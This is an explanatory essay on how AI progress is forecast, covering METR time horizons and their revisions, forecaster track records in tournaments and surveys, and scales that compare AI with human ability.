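If the base $B$ is 10, one person in ten can answer a level 1 question and one in a hundred can answer a level 2 question. One person in 100,000, or about 80,000 people worldwide, can answer a question at level 5, the highest in general use. The best person in the world would be close to level 10.

An earlier version of the scales assumed a base of about 10 for every dimension. When Romero and colleagues estimated the base separately for nine groups of dimensions, they got values from about 1.3 for spatial reasoning to 32 for volume, which reflects how long a task takes a competent person. If we apply the formula directly, one person in three could answer a level 5 question in spatial reasoning, but only one in 33 million could do a level 5 task in volume. An AI that scored 5 on both would therefore be far more exceptional in volume than in spatial reasoning.

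Nobody has tested a representative sample of the world's population, so the researchers used language models to estimate what share of people would solve each problem. For example, 19% of the 15-year-olds in an international survey had solved a problem about walking speed, and the researchers asked a model what percentage of everyone alive would solve it. To check the method, they had models estimate a whole sample's results from those of a subgroup. On a set of reasoning puzzles, the best model was off by 3 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for assuming that the subgroup was typical. On school mathematics and science, the models were off by 12 to 16 points, compared with about 13 for the same assumption. The individual estimates are therefore unreliable, especially for countries unlike those that dominate the models' training text.

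The proposal also changes what "human level" means. The world's population includes babies and people with dementia, and Romero and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the standard easier for AI to meet than one based on healthy, educated adults. An AI could know far more chemistry than the typical person but less than every working chemist. AI Impacts' chess beginners knew the rules, but if most people alive don't, the 1957 program was better at chess than the typical person when it first ran.

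The scale measures how rare an ability is among people, which isn't the same as how hard it is to build. Hardly anyone can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head, but a pocket calculator can do it. Romero and colleagues cite evidence that AI fails more often on questions that people find difficult, so rarity and difficulty for AI are related. But a forecaster can't assume that AI will take as long to get from level 3 to level 4 as it took to get from level 2 to level 3.

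### Does progress change at human level?

In chess, the curve of computer ratings shows no visible change at the point where machines passed Kasparov. The best program gained about 43 Elo points a year from 1957 to 2006 and about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020, when the leading program was rated 3558. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the later ratings come largely from games between programs.

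Human level may matter more when AI learns by imitating people. The internet has much more ordinary writing than writing by the best thinkers in any field, so a model might quickly learn to perform like an average person and then improve more slowly. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers removes this limit, as it did in mathematics, because the model no longer needs examples from people better than it is.

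Progress can also slow near human level because people are already close to the best possible result. Once a program names 95% of photographs correctly, it has only 5 points left to gain. A similar limit may explain why the gap on Metaculus hardly changed between spring and summer 2026, after narrowing by about 20 points in a year. Some events are nearly unpredictable, so neither professionals nor machines can improve much on those questions. But two seasons are too few to tell whether progress has reached a limit or only paused.

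For tasks that combine many skills, there may be no single point at which AI reaches human level. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes the common assumption that all intelligences can be ranked along one line, with people as the benchmark. Alexander thought in 2017 that self-driving cars already had better reflexes than people and never got lost, but coped worse with ice or with an animal running into the road. Their average ability was between that of a bad driver and a good one, although no human driver had that mix of abilities. Better reflexes would have raised the average without making the cars safer on ice.

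## Does measuring tasks by human working time forecast AI better?

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes half the time. Forecasters can use it without having to decide when AI reaches human level. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, METR's chart of rising horizons spread widely, often with the suggestion that AI may soon replace a large proportion of office workers. That conclusion holds only if longer tasks are harder for AI and METR's tasks resemble the work people are paid for.

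### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They get the same instructions as the models and work as fast as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the human time for a task is usually the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long.

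A model then attempts each task six times, and a program usually marks the results. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, $p$, to the human time, $t$:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

A better model has a higher $\alpha$, and its log-odds of success fall by $\beta$ each time the task length doubles. At a 50% chance of success, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is $t = 2^{\alpha/\beta}$.

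Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its odds of success are four to one in favor at half an hour and four to one against at eight hours. The odds are even at the midpoint between those lengths on a logarithmic scale. That midpoint is two hours, because doubling half an hour twice gives two hours and doubling it twice more gives eight. The model's 50% horizon is therefore two hours, while its 80% horizon is only half an hour.

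A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works. The model's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can also be far from 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of similar length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR also requires a task to be a single piece of work, so it would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

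### From seven months to 3.6

In March 2025, METR reported that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives these doubling times:

| Models included | Old tasks | January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 197 days, using old estimates for models before 2023 |
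| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The most quoted January figure is 131 days, or about 4.3 months, down from the original seven months. About half of the drop comes from leaving out models released before 2023, and the rest from the new tasks, which lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for newer models. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones, so the two sets don't measure exactly the same thing.

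*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) revised METR's estimate again on November 20, putting the doubling time at about 3.6 months. It reported horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that pace, horizons grow about tenfold per year, compared with a little over threefold at the original rate. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January revision, had already described growth as tenfold per year but predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of developers' computing. The November estimate does not yet show that slowdown.

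### Cotra's two forecasts for 2026

A forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report and now works at METR, shows how this trend works in practice. On January 14, 2026, the longest horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. She forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published that March, Cotra explained that she had forecast 24 hours because the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 and recent growth might have been faster. By then METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. She now expected a horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year.

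The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra knew this and relied more on the results on individual tasks. The test included 19 software engineering tasks thought to take people more than eight hours, and Cotra noted that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her first forecast and about a quarter of her second. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach about 35 hours by the end of December, still far below 100. But the two forecasts were for different things. The first was for the longest horizon METR would report, so the November figure is a fair test of it. The second was for the horizon on the kind of software tasks METR was already using, if anyone could still measure it.

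METR warned in May that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable because the test had too few long tasks. The test can't distinguish a model with a 27-hour horizon from one with a 100-hour horizon. The newer tasks can, but they are harder, perhaps in ways that human working time doesn't capture. If so, the same model could have a shorter horizon on the new tasks than on the old ones.

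The forecast may also have missed because its starting point was too high. At the 131-day doubling time, a 12-hour horizon in early February would have grown to about 55 hours by November 20. Starting from 5.3 hours, the bottom of the interval, gives about 24 hours. Cotra may therefore have reacted too strongly to one noisy estimate, and her January forecast may have done well because it stayed closer to the longer trend.

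### Who timed the long tasks?

Cotra's 12-hour figure was so uncertain partly because few people had done the long tasks. In the January set, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks expected to take eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of all 228 tasks lacked usable measured times.

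Timing people on long tasks is slow and expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people do each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. A model can finish the same tasks in a fraction of the time, so developers may release its successor before the human baseline is ready.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler (2026) checked how much errors in the human times matter by adding the uncertainty in those times to METR's calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less stable. An error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

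METR's estimates also depend on its choice of curve. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that other reasonable curves shorten recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and lengthen their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Even a few failures on easy tasks make the usual curve much less steep, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one.

People often fail long tasks too, and METR's averages leave out those attempts. Including them raised the horizons by 28 to 47% in ErnestScribbler's analysis. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for comparing a model's success rate with people's at each task length. If only a third of skilled people finish a 20-hour task, a model that finishes it a third of the time has matched them, yet METR's 50% rule puts the task beyond the model's horizon. METR gives the human success rates little weight because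 its participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks.

### Do longer tasks get steadily harder for AI?

A forecaster who extends a curve of time horizons assumes that each doubling is roughly the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, tested this assumption with METR's data for 26 models. They looked at which models solved each task to estimate how hard it was for AI, then compared that difficulty with how long the task took people.

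Tasks that took people longer were generally harder for AI over the whole range, but difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in horizons from GPT-4 (about four minutes) to the models of early 2025 may have required less improvement than METR's chart suggests.

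Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons grew exponentially. Outside the flat stretch, difficulty rose at a nearly constant rate with each doubling of human time, which is what a forecaster needs. The evidence for human time as a measure of difficulty for AI is therefore stronger than the evidence for mental age or a PhD. It is weakest for long tasks, because most of the human times for these tasks are estimates.

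### Tested software and everyday work

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In follow-up work on other fields, METR found similar exponential growth but very different time horizons, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster recent progress on three measures, but these measures mainly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

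The people METR times are also new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day. As METR itself points out, someone who already knows a company's code would often finish sooner, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do an experienced employee's day of work. METR also found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their scores drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole. For example, a program may pass every automatic test but be so badly organized that it's hard to maintain.

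METR's November update added tasks that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

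The writer Ramez Naam argues that the gap between the tests and real work is enormous. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares estimated METR horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For September 1, 2026, he gives an estimated METR horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which implies a horizon of about 12 minutes there, and 177 times Google's, which implies about 9 minutes.

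But the 26.7-hour figure is an extrapolation from Epoch's index of AI capabilities, not a METR measurement. METR's own November figure of up to 27 hours is for 50% reliability, and the 80% horizon is always shorter, so part of the 133-fold gap probably comes from the extrapolation. Some of the tasks that employees gave the models may also have been impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. When he compared the same models on both measures, the gaps were 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google.

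Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. The growth rate matters more for forecasting than the size of the gap. If the horizon on real work lagged by a constant factor of 33, it would reach today's test results after five doublings, or about 18 months at METR's latest rate. If it grows more slowly than the horizon on tests, the gap will keep widening. Four months of data from one company are not enough to tell which is happening.

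### When one person's hours stop measuring difficulty

Even an accurately timed project may be easier than its length suggests. Cotra points out that several people can't usefully split the work of fixing one failing test, because each step depends on what the last one showed. But if one developer would need a month to build an online shop, a team can divide the work, with one person writing the checkout page and another the inventory system. She describes many projects lasting months as collections of tasks that each take a few weeks.

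If a project can be split completely into parts, an AI that can do each part can do the whole project, with other copies handing out the parts and keeping records. The AI's time horizon, measured in hours of one person's work, could then jump from weeks to years without a comparable jump in ability. One of Cotra's colleagues suggested measuring how long a large team would take instead. One person and a team usually take about the same time on tasks of up to about 20 hours, so the choice of measure made little difference in METR's earlier tests.

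Cotra doubts that projects divide this cleanly. Splitting a six-month project so well that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. But AI agents are cheap enough to run, and can keep working long enough, to write far more plans and records than a human team would. By March, given very precise instructions, they had written web browsers and compilers (programs that translate code into a form computers can run). These projects would have taken one person weeks or months. She thought the agents' time horizon on such work was already above 100 hours.

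This makes long horizons harder to interpret. A 1,000-hour horizon might mean that a model can pursue one difficult idea for half a working year, as mathematicians do when they work on a hard conjecture. It might instead mean that the model can complete many moderately difficult pieces and join them together, which may be most of what a large software project needs.

### How the AI Futures Model turns hours into dates

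The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, built the most detailed forecast based on time horizons. Its model originally predicted when an "Automated Coder" would arrive, an AI good enough that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The forecaster chooses the time horizon such an AI would need and estimates how fast horizons are growing. The model uses these to calculate how much effective compute the AI would require, then projects when a developer will have that much. It also accounts for AI speeding up the research.

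Kokotajlo moved his forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028 between the start of the year and April. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons. METR had revised its tasks and tested new models, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

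A simplified version of the model shows which of the last two changes mattered more. Suppose the 80% horizon is now one hour, a working year is 2,000 hours, and growth stays at a constant rate:

| Horizon required | Doubling time | Months to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Three working years | 5.5 months | 69 |
| Three working years | 4 months | 50 |
| One working year | 4 months | 44 |

The faster doubling time brings the date forward by 19 months, while reducing the requirement by two thirds brings it forward by only 6. As in the biological anchors report, a large error in the human quantity changes the forecast less when growth is fast. That only helps if some finite horizon is enough for an Automated Coder. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method had "huge weaknesses". They didn't know what horizon would be enough, or whether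 any finite one would be. People also disagreed about how much each doubling would take compared with the last, which could change the date enormously.

They therefore added two other ways to estimate when coding would be automated, neither of which requires a human equivalent for the finished system. One extrapolates the growth in AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates the growth in how much AI speeds up software engineers.

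The forecast moved again in November, mainly because of a different kind of METR report, in which METR used internal data at Anthropic to estimate that the company's AI progress was about twice as fast as its historical rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

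In August Kokotajlo gave even odds that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive before 2029. A company with such an AI would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. In November all the forecasters expected such an AI in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. None of these dates has passed. The new estimate rests on uncertain evidence, since METR wouldn't be surprised by an overall speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

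### Does the prediction come from the hours or the curve?

METR calculates each model's horizon without using its release date. The exponential growth appears only when METR plots the horizons against time, and the method doesn't explain why they grow that way. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied the method to a set of mathematical programming puzzles. It found the horizons useful for ranking models, but treated them as summaries of results on those puzzles, not as an account of how models solve them.

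An error that scales all the human times equally doesn't change the doubling time. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles as well, and the time between doublings stays the same. Only errors that change with task length can alter the trend. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR had recruited stronger people for harder tasks. In that case METR would have underestimated how long the long tasks take, and AI would be improving faster than METR reports.

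Measuring tasks by human working time still has an advantage over ordinary benchmark scores, because METR can put a task that takes a few seconds and one that takes days on the same scale and keep adding longer ones. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y...* argues that benchmark scores can usually show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. Percentage scores also stop being useful near 100%, as GPQA's did.

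The human times may not need to be very accurate to be useful for forecasting. *WeirdML Time Horizons* used a different set of tasks and had a language model estimate how long they would take people, yet the horizons from June 2023 to February 2026 followed a single smooth curve. Different assumptions about the people, such as whether they could use AI, could raise or lower the curve.

But measuring tasks by human time doesn't guarantee a reliable trend. Researchers also measured time horizons for models that had to answer without first writing out their reasoning. Using data from 2019 to April 2026, they forecast that these horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes in 2026. Even the bottom of its wider range, 8 minutes, is above the 2028 forecast.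 Human time was still a usable scale for that test, but the growth rate had changed.

A forecaster using METR's main trend in January 2026 faced the same problem. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes on the revised tasks. Over a year, doubling every seven months would have raised this to about 18 hours, and doubling every 131 days to about 37 hours. METR's November figure fell between the two. Both forecasts measured AI by human working time, so the forecaster couldn't use that measure to choose between them.

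## Have forecasters done better with human comparisons or with trend lines?

Researchers could compare the two approaches by giving one group of forecasters a human comparison and another a chart of past scores, then checking which group answers the same questions more accurately. Nobody seems to have done this for AI. The nearest substitute is a record of many forecasts made in advance, which is safer evidence than one famous prediction that may have been lucky. But most of these records don't show how the forecasters reached their answers, so they test the two approaches only indirectly. The records are also short, and Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, concluded that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check how reliable its methods are.

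### A tournament that ended a month before ChatGPT

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes the 169 participants as 80 superforecasters, who had good records in earlier tournaments, and 89 experts on AI and other risks. They argued in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their forecasts until October 31, a month before ChatGPT came out.

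By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of them concerned AI tests, and participants had given low probabilities to what AI went on to achieve:

| Test | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, high-school competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
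| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, especially the superforecasters. The four tests aren't independent, though, because all four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models.

Across all 38 questions, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The participants' median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and none that it beat trend extrapolation.

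The apparent advantage of trend lines may not hold for AI alone, because the questions also covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons and climate technology. The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. But a forecast of no change would have been badly wrong about the AI benchmarks.

### What the teams wrote down

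Most of the rationales Hadshar quotes are about long-range questions, such as when AGI will arrive, and few compare AI with people. One team described its main disagreement as "projecting from very recent trends compared to taking the long view". The long view included about 75 years of optimistic predictions about AI, and several teams mentioned predictions that Kurzweil got wrong.

The teams made two comparisons with humans. Some members of one team gave a reason to expect AGI later: they thought it would require a greater understanding of human mental processes. Other teams cited Cotra's biological anchors report as a reason to expect it earlier. The first argument would have been a poor guide to the mathematical olympiad, where developers reached gold level within three years by training language models, without first working out how people think. But whether AGI requires that understanding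 is still an open question.

The tournament also shows that people can extend a trend badly. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that the superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by the end of 2024 was 35 million dollars. Epoch AI estimates that a developer had already spent more than that on a run by 2023. Many participants had multiplied the current cost by a modest factor. Some used old data on the price of computing and so predicted future prices higher than current ones.

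Hadshar then put the superforecasters' figures for chip prices, spending and algorithms into Cotra's model and left her anchors unchanged. The median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. Both versions use the same comparison with the brain, so the whole forty-year difference comes from the trends. The superforecasters probably didn't accept that comparison, though. When the organizers asked them directly, they gave transformative AI about a 4% chance by 2070, whereas the model with their inputs gives about 35%.

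### Forecasts for the end of 2025

A later group of forecasters came much closer. The website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict the best AI scores at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI compared their medians with the results:

| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
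| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The median forecasts were almost exactly right on both RE-Bench, where a score of 1 equals the result that human experts achieved, and FrontierMath, which has no such human unit. However, some of the FrontierMath forecasts were easier to make than they look. OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey, so people who took it into account had a much smaller rise to predict.

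Only a few dozen respondents explained their answers. Based on their explanations, Epoch AI suspects that the forecasts for Cybench were too low partly because people argued that the test was hard instead of extending the trend in its scores. They also expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

Extending the trend led forecasters to underestimate revenue. Many survey respondents assumed that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would double or triple in a year, and the median forecast was $16 billion. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold, to $30.4 billion. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion.

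We can't conclude from the good benchmark forecasts that people have learned to predict AI. Half of these respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the group was unusually inclined to expect fast progress, and progress in 2025 was fast. That half predicted higher scores on average than the other half but was no more accurate.

The choice of benchmarks also favors forecasters who extend a rising line. People who write forecasting questions have little reason to pick a test on which every model scores zero, or a test that models have already mastered, so they tend to pick tests whose scores are about to move. All five benchmarks in the 2025 survey were computer tasks, so its results don't show whether the same forecasters would have been too optimistic about a robot clearing a table.

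Forecasters' tendency to underestimate progress seems specific to benchmarks. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analyzed 69 resolved questions from a contest that began before the language-model boom. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Across all the questions, Prieto found no bias in either direction.

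### Milestones that limit AI to a human amount of practice

The closest thing to a direct test is a 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). The 352 respondents had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Besides answering questions about human-level AI, they estimated when 32 narrower milestones would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach the milestone within a year if it chose to. A random subset of at least 24 researchers considered each milestone.

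At least three of the milestones restricted how much practice the AI could have. One, for example, required it to win at Go after only as many games as a professional has played. Most of the others set no such limit. Levermore (2023) judged which had become feasible by February 2023. The table gives the year by which the median researcher thought each one had an even chance:

| Milestone | Limit on practice | Even chance by | Met by February 2023 |
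|---|---|---|---|
| New Atari games | 20 minutes of training | 2021 | No |
| Labeling a new kind of object | One example | 2024 | No |
| Go | As many games as a professional | About the end of 2024 | No |
| World Series of Poker | None | 2019 | Yes |
| Angry Birds | None | 2020 | No |
| StarCraft | None | 2021 | No |
| Answering factual questions better than experts | None | 2021 | Yes |
| Folding laundry as well as people | None | End of 2021 | No |
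| Writing good Python code | None | 2026 | Yes |
| Proving and generating top theorems | None | 2066 | No |

Of the three milestones with a limit, only the Atari one was due by Levermore's cutoff, and AI missed it. AI met four of the seven milestones without a limit that were due. One missed date is far too little to show that researchers are worse at predicting when AI will learn as quickly as people. AI also missed two of the three game milestones among those seven, and even these results depend on judgment, since Levermore counted StarCraft as unmet although AlphaStar had beaten a strong professional.

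The Atari forecast was also closer than a plain "no" suggests. When the researchers answered, DQN's 924 hours of practice per game were nearly 2,800 times the milestone's 20 minutes. By 2021, EfficientZero could match the human baseline's median score after two hours, only six times the milestone's limit. GPT-6 Astra has since learned other unfamiliar games in very few moves, but only after an enormous amount of earlier training. Limiting practice made good sense in 2016, when a program started each game from scratch, but it's much less clear what the limit should cover for a model already trained on most of the internet.

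The forecast date for the Go milestone has passed without any widely reported success. AlphaGo Zero had played far more games than a person could play in a lifetime, but once programs could beat every professional, developers had little reason to build one that trained on fewer games. The survey asked what would be feasible, to avoid this problem, but a milestone is hard to score when no laboratory attempts it.

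### Did the researchers judge difficulty by human standards?

Two of the milestones concern Atari games. The researchers gave AI an even chance of learning new games from 20 minutes of training by 2021, and an even chance of beating professional testers at all Atari games, with no limit on practice, by 2026. *atari early* argues that the second was probably feasible well before 2026, although Levermore counted it as unmet. If that's right, the researchers put the two in the wrong order. Picking up a game in 20 minutes is much easier for a person than beating professionals at every game, but unlimited practice made the second task easier for AI.

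Forecasts for laundry and mathematics show a similar reversal. The median researcher expected AI to fold laundry as well as people by the end of 2021, but to prove and generate top theorems only by 2066. AI still couldn't fold laundry that well in early 2023, by Levermore's judgment, but in 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about distances between points, a central problem in geometry. The mathematics milestone also required AI to come up with the theorems, so it may not have been fully met, but the forecast now looks decades too late. Moravec's paradox would have suggested that mathematics would come first. The researchers may have ranked tasks by how hard people find them, which would fit their dates, but the survey doesn't record their reasoning.

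They did much better on the overall pace. Levermore judged that AI had met 10 of the 32 milestones, and the researchers' answers implied about 9. To grade the individual forecasts, Levermore used the Brier score:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability a forecaster gave to milestone $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Multiplying or dividing the time to all their predicted dates by 1.5 made the score worse.

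But someone who gave every milestone the same 28% chance, the average that the researchers' answers imply, would have scored about 0.22. The researchers' opinions about which milestones would come first therefore added little, although Levermore's method of rounding probabilities down penalized them somewhat. Levermore says AI advanced faster than the researchers expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

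Their answers about human-level AI were far less stable. Grace and colleagues asked some of them when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast reached 50% after 45 years. They asked others the logically similar question of when machines could do the same for every occupation, and that forecast reached 50% after 122 years. The answers also depended on the form of the question. Respondents asked how many years it would take for such machines to have an even chance of existing gave a median of 40, but those asked for the probability after 40 years put it at only 30%.

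Later editions of the survey had the same problem. Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, to 2047, while the 2023 median for the automation of all labor was 2116. A forecaster who extrapolates from benchmark scores at least doesn't have to decide what counts as human level.

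### A scale with no people on it

Individual benchmarks make poor trend lines because models reach the top score within a few years, sometimes within months. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by joining 38 benchmarks into one scale. Their data consisted of 1,324 scores from 179 models, and they assumed that

$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

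$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$ and $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%, and $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply the score rises on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The method fits all the capabilities and difficulties to the scores together, so it can compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

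GPT-4.5 has a capability of 2.09 on this scale, and GPT-5 has 2.65. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 2.09 and a steepness of 4. GPT-4.5 would score 50% on it and GPT-5 about 90%. Both would score nearly 100% on a much easier benchmark and close to zero on a much harder one, so no single benchmark can be used to measure progress for long.

The calculation doesn't use human baselines, release dates or compute. Even so, the capabilities of the best models rose in a roughly straight line over time, by about 0.55 units a year. But the scale reduces each model to a single number, which hides differences such as the Claude models' strength in coding and weakness with images. It is also biased toward mathematics and reasoning because the benchmarks are.

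Ho and colleagues forecast from a trend line and use human time to explain what the scores mean. They admit that a capability score of 3 means little to a reader, so they converted their scale into METR's time horizons, with which it correlates closely. Their formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours, compared with METR's measurement of 2 hours and 17 minutes.

Ho and colleagues tested such a line by extending the trend using only data from before September 2024 and comparing it with what happened over the following year. The forecast was slightly too low. They had deliberately picked a hard starting date, just before OpenAI released its first model that reasoned at length before answering. They ran the test after the fact and on a single period, but an error that small at such a turning point is a good result.

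The trend line would have done worse over a longer period. When Ho and colleagues estimated from the data when the trend changed, they got April 2024, with growth of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after it. Someone who kept to the slower rate for two years after the change would end up about 0.67 units too low, more than the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July 2026, Wiblin says that the index Epoch AI built from this method was still rising two to three times as fast as before September 2024. Wiblin also notes that other ways of analyzing the data show a smaller acceleration.

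Aschenbrenner's comparison with people led him to expect progress from giving models time to think, a few months before the first reasoning model came out. Forecasters can't predict this kind of change by extending a trend line. But he couldn't use the comparison to estimate how much faster progress would become, and he extended the trend to get his dates.
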